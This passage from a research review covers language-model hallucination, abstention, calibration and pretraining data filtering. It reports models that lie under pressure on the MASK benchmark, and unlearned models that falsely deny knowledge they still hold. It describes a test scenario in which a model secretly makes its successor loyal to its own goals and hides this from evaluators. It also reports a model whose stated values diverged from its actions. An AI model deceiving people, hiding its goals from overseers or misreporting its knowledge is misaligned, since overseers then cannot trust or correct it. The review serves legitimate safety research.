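which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points, and guessing all 3,650 birthdays would score 10 − 10,920 = −10,910. If a model can narrow a birthday down to two equally likely dates, it should still decline at this threshold, but it should answer if the threshold is 40%.

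Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, compares two models on the factual test SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

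The incentive also discourages developers from adopting known remedies. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but lowered accuracy for all four. They recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can decide whether to guess based on how heavily errors are penalized.

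Models don't always decline more questions when told to meet a higher threshold for answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a test of eight open models in which raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share of questions they declined by only −0.6 to +4.8 percentage points.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, had more success with a prompt that stated the scoring rules, asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so answering had the higher expected score only when the model's chance of being right was above 70%. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of a set of questions on mostly obscure subjects, down from 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. The researchers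 also made it guess on the questions it had declined, and found that it had declined 64% of all the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of all those it would have got right.

### Reasoning training and abstention

If rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, reinforcement learning for reasoning should make models guess more, because it usually rewards only correct solutions to maths or programming problems. Two studies from 2025 examined how this training affects abstention.

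*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out something essential. For example, one user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. The researchers also took ordinary maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

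When they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24% less on average than the models they were made from. They did worse even in maths and science, the subjects of their additional training, and often invented the missing information. The average comes from only two pairs of models, both released by early 2025, so the exact figure may not apply to current systems.

Tests on the open Tülu models, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, help to locate the cause. Abstention generally improved when the models learned from example answers and human preferences, except on questions with missing context. It then got worse during the final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Model size made almost no difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

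Letting one model reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 helped it solve more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, even when they go on to answer an unsolvable one. At least some of these models seem to detect that a problem is unsolvable but fail to act on it.

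Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 maths problems. They had a language model make some of the problems unanswerable. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, from a list that runs from 1 to 69. The unanswerable version omits "starting with 1", so other lists also fit. A model with ordinary reinforcement training assumed that there were 18 numbers, found a list from 27 to 44, and answered 37.

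Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know. Even so, one Qwen model's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8% after ordinary training. The other three models ended with refusal rates of 1% or less.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. These are the results for the same Qwen model:

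| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| Grade-school maths solved | 90% | 85% |
| Competition problems solved (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

Changing the reward made a large difference, and a small share of new problems was enough for three of the four models. The smallest model still declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems and needed a larger share of such examples in training.

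The result for factual questions is harder to interpret. Although the model was trained only on maths, it declined almost every unanswerable factual question, such as where all aliens are located. That could mean it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge, as Shi and colleagues believe. But all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so the model might also have declined many factual questions it could answer.

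Most of these questions also differ from those that withholding facts creates. A model has to read the question carefully to notice that a maths problem lacks a condition, but it has to judge its own memory to notice that it doesn't know Napoleon's birthplace.

### Evidence that reasoning improves calibration

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found an apparently opposite effect. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions on six sets of answerable questions. Each model answered each question, then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

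Greater accuracy does not explain why the reasoning models were better calibrated. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary version, at 57% against 64%. Yet its expected calibration error was lower, at 0.209 against 0.246, and its AUROC was higher, at 0.721 against 0.643. The reasoning models considered alternatives and revised their confidence while reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues removed these steps, calibration got worse. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained examples of such reasoning.

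The studies differ mainly in that Yoon and colleagues asked models directly for a confidence level, while Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models volunteered their doubts. The reasoning models in the second study often wrote down doubts and then left them out of the answer, so the direct request in the first study may have brought out doubts that models would otherwise have ignored. The second study also included questions that had no answer, while every question in the first had one.

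Other studies show that the benefit for calibration is not general:

- Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, while a system that could search for evidence reached 89.3%.
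- *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports good calibration on two older tests, where models get nearly everything right, but poor calibration on SimpleQA and on difficult science questions.
- In a forecasting test, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst calibration error of the models tested, 0.395. The best was 0.120.

The type of training also affects how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded Qwen3-8B only for right answers to maths problems improved the model's accuracy but raised a measure of its overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that results depend on when researchers measure confidence. A model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began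 to reason, but once it had started, its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. A model trained to imitate another showed nearly the reverse, and late in its reasoning it could be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

The same training can make a model's calibration worse and its abstention better. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that a later stage of training made models about 9 percentage points more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, but improved their scores under a rule that penalised wrong answers and allowed abstention. A good calibration score therefore does not show whether a model will decline to answer when it should.

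### Rewarding abstention

Several 2026 studies built abstention into the reward for factual questions. These studies are closer to the case of withheld facts because their questions have answers that the model may not know.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared different rewards on Natural Questions, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answering from memory.

| Reward | Right | Declined | Wrong |
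|---|---|---|---|
| No training, prompt allows abstention | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Right +1, declined 0, wrong −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument. This model still gave fewer wrong answers than before, because it got more questions right. But wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0% for a Qwen model that had declined 32.5% of the questions before training. So whether a model gives more wrong answers when it stops abstaining depends on how much it abstained before and how much its accuracy improves.

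The fixed penalty made the Llama model too cautious. In this kind of training, a model answers each question several times, and the algorithm strengthens the answers that score above the average for that question. Early on, many questions get only wrong answers and refusals. The refusals always score higher, so the model learns to decline before it learns to find right answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) also warns that models trained to abstain can become too conservative.

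KARL bases the reward on a group of attempts at the same question. If at least one attempt is right, the algorithm treats the question as answerable and penalises refusals as well as errors. Otherwise, it rewards refusals. A first stage uses a simple right-or-wrong reward for part of the data, which gives the model time to improve its answers. The benefit carried over to biomedical questions outside the training data, where wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5% and right answers rose from 55.8% to 57.7%. But the method cannot distinguish knowledge from luck, because a single correct guess marks a question as answerable.

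*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for abstaining controls how many right answers a model gives up to avoid wrong ones. Moderate rewards worked best for larger models.

Reinforcement learning does not always teach a model when to abstain. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-14B to follow different confidence thresholds and found no consistent gain. They trained on only 504 questions, so a larger experiment might have succeeded. They had better results leaving the model unchanged and training a separate component to decide whether to show its answers. On trivia questions, this system answered 30.9% of the questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, while a filter based on the original model's own confidence answered 20.2%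 and got 23.0% of those wrong. On a second set of questions, however, the system scored worse than one that declined everything.

### Models that favour reasoning over trivia

Microsoft designed its small phi models to use their limited capacity for reasoning. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the result of a particular Premier League football match as an example of a fact to leave out of the training data. Such a fact might be useful in a very large model, but omitting it from a small model's data leaves more capacity for reasoning. The developers selected web pages they expected to teach reasoning and added text written by other language models.

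The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes teaching phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, to decline questions it could not answer. The model first attempted trivia questions several times, to estimate how often it was right. GPT-4o wrote right answers, wrong answers and refusals, along with unanswerable versions of the questions. In the first stage of training, phi-4 learned to give the right answer to questions it usually got right, and to decline those it usually got wrong as well as the unanswerable ones. In the second stage, it learned to prefer right answers to refusals and refusals to wrong answers.

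After this and its other post-training, phi-4 declined to answer 81% of SimpleQA questions, up from 3%. Wrong answers fell from 90% to 16%, and right answers fell from 7% to 3%. The model's score got worse under the usual scoring, but its developers considered the new behaviour better. They also admit that it can still invent a biography when asked about a plausible name.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, reason well for their size but know few obscure facts. Their training text focused on science, mathematics, code and general knowledge. According to the model card, the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 16.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 78.2% wrongly. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, answered 6.7% correctly and 91.4% wrongly. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the hallucination rate. OpenAI explains that smaller models know less about the world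 and tend to hallucinate more.

### Do models that know less guess more?

A model that knows less has more chances to give a wrong answer, even if it is no more inclined to guess. To separate the two, we can ignore the questions a model got right and ask how often it answered the rest wrongly instead of declining. The last column does this for SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
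|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 before post-training | 7% | 90% | 3% | 97% |
| phi-4 | 3% | 16% | 81% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7% | 91% | 2% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17% | 78% | 5% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

By this measure, gpt-oss-20b guessed about as readily as o4-mini, although it had much less factual knowledge. Its higher hallucination rate mostly reflects that gap. Phi-4 had the least knowledge and guessed least. In this small group, a model's readiness to guess had little to do with its factual knowledge.

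AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, separates knowledge from guessing in the same way. The website Live in the Future listed results for models from spring 2026, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-5.5's results show that a model can know a lot and still guess most of the time when it does not know the answer. It answered 57% of the questions correctly but gave a wrong answer to 86% of the rest, or about 37% of all questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a wrong answer to 50% of the questions it did not get right, and Claude Opus 4.7 to 36%.

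Models cannot differ in their knowledge of things that do not exist, so questions about such things are a useful way to compare how often they guess. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to say that a species was unknown. The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The best model was gpt-5-nano, a small model that did slightly better than the full GPT-5, but the worst was also small, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. OpenAI suggests that a small model may sometimes find it easier to recognise its limits. For example, a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

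None of these comparisons can show whether missing facts cause guessing, because the models also differ in size, training text and later training. The two versions of phi-4 share the same pretraining, so the difference between them comes from post-training rather than from the facts that Microsoft left out. Cohen and colleagues' paired models are better suited to the question, but the anonymised model abstained more often than its counterpart when both were given retrieved passages, so the result doesn't show how readily it would guess from memory.

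## Does keeping bad behaviour out of the training data make a model more honest?

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. These were guesses rather than lies, because the model had no settled belief to contradict. Guessing and overconfidence are therefore weak evidence about a model's honesty, which researchers have to test separately.

No published study seems to apply such a test to a model whose pretraining left out facts or a whole subject. Several experiments have instead withheld examples of bad conduct, such as toxic language or stories about treacherous AI systems. Filtering out such examples made models behave better in one experiment and worse in another. In both, adding examples of good conduct worked better than filtering.

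### How researchers test honesty

The MASK benchmark contains about 1,500 examples, each about a fact that researchers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Ren and colleagues ask the model about the fact neutrally three times to establish what it believes, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They then compare this belief with what the model says under pressure. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and software compares the claims. In a sample of 150 examples, this procedure agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

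Of the ten models with published rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. As a check, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its answer matched the test's result in 83.6% of cases.

The scoring would need to change before it could fairly judge a model with few facts, because a model's honesty score rises with every example on which it has no consistent belief. Suppose a standard model has beliefs about 80 of 100 facts and lies about 40 of those, while a model with few facts has beliefs about 20 and lies about 10. Their scores are 60% and 90%, although each lies about half of what it believes. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so the scoring may also explain part of the fall in honesty that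 Ren and colleagues found as computing power increased.

One solution is to leave out facts the model doesn't know. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) does this with Liars' Bench, a test with 537 prompts that tell the model to deceive a user about a fact and 263 that tell it to be honest. The researchers drop every item the model gets wrong when asked plainly.

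Another solution is to supply the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in MASK. One of them gives the model facts privately in its prompt and encourages it to tell the user something else. That part of the test could be used unchanged on a model that remembers almost nothing.

### Honesty after fine-tuning and unlearning

Researchers have used MASK to measure how bad examples in fine-tuning data affect honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes fine-tuning several models on mixtures of normal examples and bad medical ones. Dishonesty increased less in every model as the share of bad examples fell from 50% to 1%, but even very small shares could have a substantial effect. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reported that 1% of bad examples was enough to lower honesty by more than 20%. On a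 separate deception test, a Qwen model did clearly worse with 2% bad examples, while a Llama model did so only at about 30%.

Careful selection of fine-tuning data therefore seems to protect honesty. But all these models were pretrained on text about lies and deception, so the results don't show what would happen if developers filtered that text as well.

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) used nine unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from already trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They call an unlearned model honest if it admits that it doesn't know the subject and gives the same answer when asked again. Under the definition in MASK, by contrast, a model that invents an answer about something it has truly forgotten is wrong but not lying.

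Unlearning alone rarely led a model to decline questions it could no longer answer. The model declined 1.9% of questions before RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the subject, and 1.4% after. Further training to answer "I don't know" raised this to 63%, but when asked each question twice, the model declined both times on only 26%. A method that Gu and colleagues designed to make refusals more stable reached 61% the first time and 45% both times.

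Some of the admissions of ignorance were false. One method trained a model to answer "I don't know", but the model still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same subject. This comes closest to a lie in MASK's sense, because the model denied knowledge it still had. Other models often chose "I don't know" when it was the last option in a list, but they chose an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California roughly as often when that was the last option instead.

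### Withholding knowledge of people

An older idea is to make a model less able to deceive by keeping it ignorant of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) called for more work on advanced AI that does not model humans. A system that understands human psychology can predict people's mistakes and find ways to manipulate them.

A system that knows what people tend to approve of is also harder to check. If it designs a city's transport network, it may produce a plan that looks good but works badly, much as a student who studies only past exams can get a high mark without knowing the subject. A plan that looks good to people is better evidence of a good plan when the system that designed it knows nothing about them.

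Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be less likely to form models of people than one trained on human text and video. Procedural data has a similar advantage, but the language models that started on it were then trained on billions of tokens of human writing. Cohen and colleagues' anonymised text hides people's identities behind labels such as PERSON74, but a model can still learn from it how people flatter, threaten and break promises.

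In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a similar proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that its reasoning stayed within those subjects. Such a system might be much less able to trick people than one with detailed models of human behaviour.

All three writers had doubts. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them, so a system might infer what its developers tried to withhold. They also say that a useful task is hard to specify without referring to what people want, and that modelling people may be the best way to perform well. Hubinger worried that a system confined to science could still build other systems without that limit. It would also be unable to help with research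 on making AI safe for people, although it might speed up the technology that makes such research urgent.

Keeping a system ignorant of people would also mean giving up some human supervision. If training rewards a system for satisfying the people who supervise its reasoning, it will learn about them.

These proposals are supported by arguments rather than experiments, and they concern a model's ability to deceive more than its honesty. A system that knew nothing about people could still state something it believed was false, but it would be worse at choosing a lie that people would believe.

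### Toxic text can make a model easier to correct

Developers commonly filter insults and hate speech out of pretraining text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this improves the finished model. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text. They added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. They trained each version twice, on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

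Without any correction, the models trained on some 4chan posts wrote more toxic text. But they also responded better to correction. These are scores on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about groups such as ethnic minorities, where 0 is the least toxic and 100 the most:

| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
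| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing away from it while the model writes. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering did little damage, and the weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model. The 4chan model's advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where weak steering brought its toxicity score to 20.1 and the clean model's to 24.8. When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again.

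Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. If each concept i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i.

A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for some concepts must overlap. In a tiny network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a rare concept overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training text, suppressing it may also disturb unrelated concepts. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly better from the internal activity of a model trained with 25% 4chan posts than from that of the clean model.

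The experiment covers one small model and one kind of bad behaviour. Li and colleagues mention that developers also tend to exclude dishonest text, but they did not test whether lying would be easier to correct in a model trained on more of it.

### Filtering compared with rewriting

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues compared removing harmful web pages with rewriting them. They scored pages from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. The rewritten versions kept the facts but explained the harm. For example, a page about postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.

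Every model then received the same kind of safety training, after which all of them refused almost every harmful request. The differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on grade-school maths, which can weaken safety training even though it contains nothing harmful:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
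| With rewritten pages from scores 1–3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on pages from scores 4–5 as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons based on harmful pages as well | 20.0% |

The researchers also added a warning tag to harmful passages in the pretraining data, so that software could steer the model away from text likely to carry the tag. This reduced the figure to about 8%.

Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on the safest pages did worse because it had never seen harmful text and so had not learned how to respond to it. That fits the toxicity results, but the safest pages also covered a narrower range of facts, which may have contributed to the difference of five percentage points. The larger improvements came from adding refusals and moral lessons, so they support teaching good conduct more than withholding examples of bad conduct. The test also measured whether a model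 refused, not whether it told the truth.

A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), suggests that timing also matters. It compared models whose safety interventions began after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% often produced the most robust models. Starting at 0% worked better when software also steered the model towards safe text during generation.

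### Stories about AI systems

A language model acting as an AI assistant may draw on the text about AI in its training data. If much of that text describes machines that deceive their makers, the model may treat deception as normal for its role. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

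The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including science fiction about unfriendly machines, which cut the pretraining text by about 9%. They trained the last two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

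The test had 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own while hiding this from evaluators. The researchers wrote documents about the situations in one group of questions but not the other, to see whether any effect carried over. Before post-training, the models chose the bad action at these rates:

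| Training text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% shows little preference either way. Filtering made the models choose the good action more often, but the added stories had a much larger effect and worked about as well without filtering as with it. After the same post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

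The model trained on stories of bad AI throughout pretraining also did better than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train away if the model was exposed to it early, as with toxicity. But adding these stories later in training could leave a model worse even after post-training.

Some of the questions concern deception, but they do not test honesty in MASK's sense, because none compares a model's statement with its belief. The models only picked answers from a list and did not have to act on them. Because of the cost of training, the researchers could not repeat the runs to measure chance variation.

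More recent work casts doubt on how well such effects last. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a fair-minded charter instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions where the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two conflicted, one model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time. The figure fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the decisions with ones that favoured profit.

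The two versions of the model still gave similar answers in conversation and endorsed the charter about equally. Baines and colleagues' result shows that a model's description of its motives can be a poor guide to what it does, though they were not testing honesty. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change caused by the training data.

### Unfamiliar subjects and unfamiliar conduct

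A model may be able to detect that it lacks knowledge of a subject without having learned anything about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining and found that models could still learn to refuse medical questions, in some cases better than an unfiltered model. They suggest that the model only has to distinguish text it has trained on from text it has not, and that unfamiliar medical terms and surrounding phrases are enough to trigger a refusal.

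The same filtered models struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. This supports the explanation, because both subjects were unfamiliar to them. A model can learn to recognise that a subject is unfamiliar without being able to tell one unfamiliar subject from another.

Toxic text is different because most of its words also appear in harmless text. The sentence "people like you should go back where you came from" contains no unusual word, so a model trained without abusive text can't detect the abuse from unfamiliar vocabulary. It needs to have learned what makes the sentence hostile. This may be why filtering can help a model refuse questions about a subject but make it worse at recognising abuse.

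Lies are harder still to recognise from the words alone. The sentence "Napoleon was born in Paris" doesn't show what the speaker believes. A filter with a list of facts could remove it as false, but would also remove honest mistakes. Filtering out stories about liars would remove many novels, histories and accounts of trials, along with much of what could teach a model what a lie is and why people object to it. The toxicity results suggest that a model trained on the filtered data might be harder to train out of lying, while the results of Tice and colleagues suggest that it might be less inclined to lie in the first place. Nobody seems to have tested which effect would be stronger.

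## Does filtering dangerous facts out of the training data remove the ability?

Filtering out examples of bad conduct had mixed results, but filtering out a whole subject has worked more consistently. Models trained without text on a chosen area of biology or medicine do much worse on questions about that area and about equally well on most others. They can still use such information when it appears in the prompt, and someone who has the missing text and can alter the weights can train much of the ability back in.

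Most of these experiments use a less harmful subject as a stand-in for weapons, partly for safety and partly because small models do so poorly on questions about real weapons that a test could hardly detect any loss of ability.

### Filtering biology out of a language model

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialised material. The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to measure knowledge related to biological weapons without asking for dangerous information.

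The full filter works in two stages. Software first checks each document for words from a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these words, about 92% of the web text, go straight into the training data. A small classifier then selects which of the others to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

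The researchers also used a cruder filter, which skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two listed words. They applied it to the general web text for all their filtered models, and it removed 8.42% of the documents. When they compared the two filters on the last 50 billion tokens, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents and the word list and classifier together removed 4.96%, so the classifier kept nearly half of what the list had flagged.

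The standard test, WMDP-Bio, would have given misleading scores, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its questions right, while random guessing gets 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also created a second test, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

On this second test, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but still higher than models treated with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking alters a model after training so that text about the dangerous topic disrupts its internal activity. The filtered models showed no overall decline on 53 unrelated academic subjects or on tests of common sense.

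Filtering had its clearest advantage when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods withstood. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

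Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect getting good training text to be the main obstacle, and note that WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on its questions and documents. Filtering may therefore protect best when the missing text is hard to find or write.

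### Supplied facts and false facts

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still read them when they are supplied. To test how this affects safety, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. An expert could answer the questions from memory, but anyone else would need the summaries, which made the answers obvious.

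The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Cohen and colleagues' anonymised models were likewise good at reading despite remembering almost nothing. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the summary, so circuit breaking and filtering complement each other. Together they also did better than either alone against several other attacks, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

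A model that lacks the filtered facts but can use them when they appear in its prompt could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database on the sensitive subject and withhold it from everyone else. A developer who releases the weights cannot control what people put in the prompt.

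The researchers also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to retrain than an ignorant one. They used a language model to rewrite documents on the withheld topic in two ways. One version contained errors that only an expert would notice, and the other replaced much of the content with high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the last stage of training.

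Training filtered models on false documents mostly failed to improve on filtering alone. The models were perhaps slightly slower to relearn the real facts, but there was no convincing gain. The false documents often raised the models' test scores, even though they were supposed to contain wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models picked up enough biology vocabulary to guess better. They also think that rewriting each document separately produced inconsistent errors rather than a coherent set of false claims.

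### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text. A biography of Napoleon might contain one sentence saying that he died of stomach cancer. If a developer wants a model without medical knowledge, discarding the biography removes a lot of history, but keeping it leaves some medical information in the training data.

A model can learn from small amounts of text scattered across many documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English training documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence. They therefore tested a filter that works on individual tokens. For example, it would remove "stomach cancer" from a biography and keep the rest.

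They chose medicine as the subject to remove and wanted to preserve everything else, including biology. To find the medical tokens, they began with an existing model whose internal activity other researchers had split into thousands of features, each with a rough meaning such as "references to health". They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens to cover whole phrases. They then used these labels to train a small classifier that needs little compute, so that they could label the full training text. The classifier reads the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.

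Rathi and Radford compared two ways of treating the medical tokens. With masking, the model still reads them but gets no training in predicting them. With removal, a placeholder also hides them from view. The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and expressed the loss of medical ability as a slowdown:

slowdown = C / C₀(L),

where C is the computing power used to train the filtered model, L is its loss on medical text, and C₀(L) is the computing power that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. A slowdown of 10 means that an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well after a tenth of the training computation.

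For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, since the models in the study covered only about a hundredfold range of computing power. Token filtering also had the advantage in a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, which doesn't depend on that figure. There it worsened medical prediction as much as document filtering did but harmed biology less.

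The largest filtered models also scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, but neither method noticeably affected scores in other subjects.

These results depend on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford switched some of the classifier's labels and found that even a small rise in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text, including much that is harmless, and training a larger model on the remainder. This worked in their experiments, but the most aggressive filters also did the most damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

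### Fluent falsehoods and refusals

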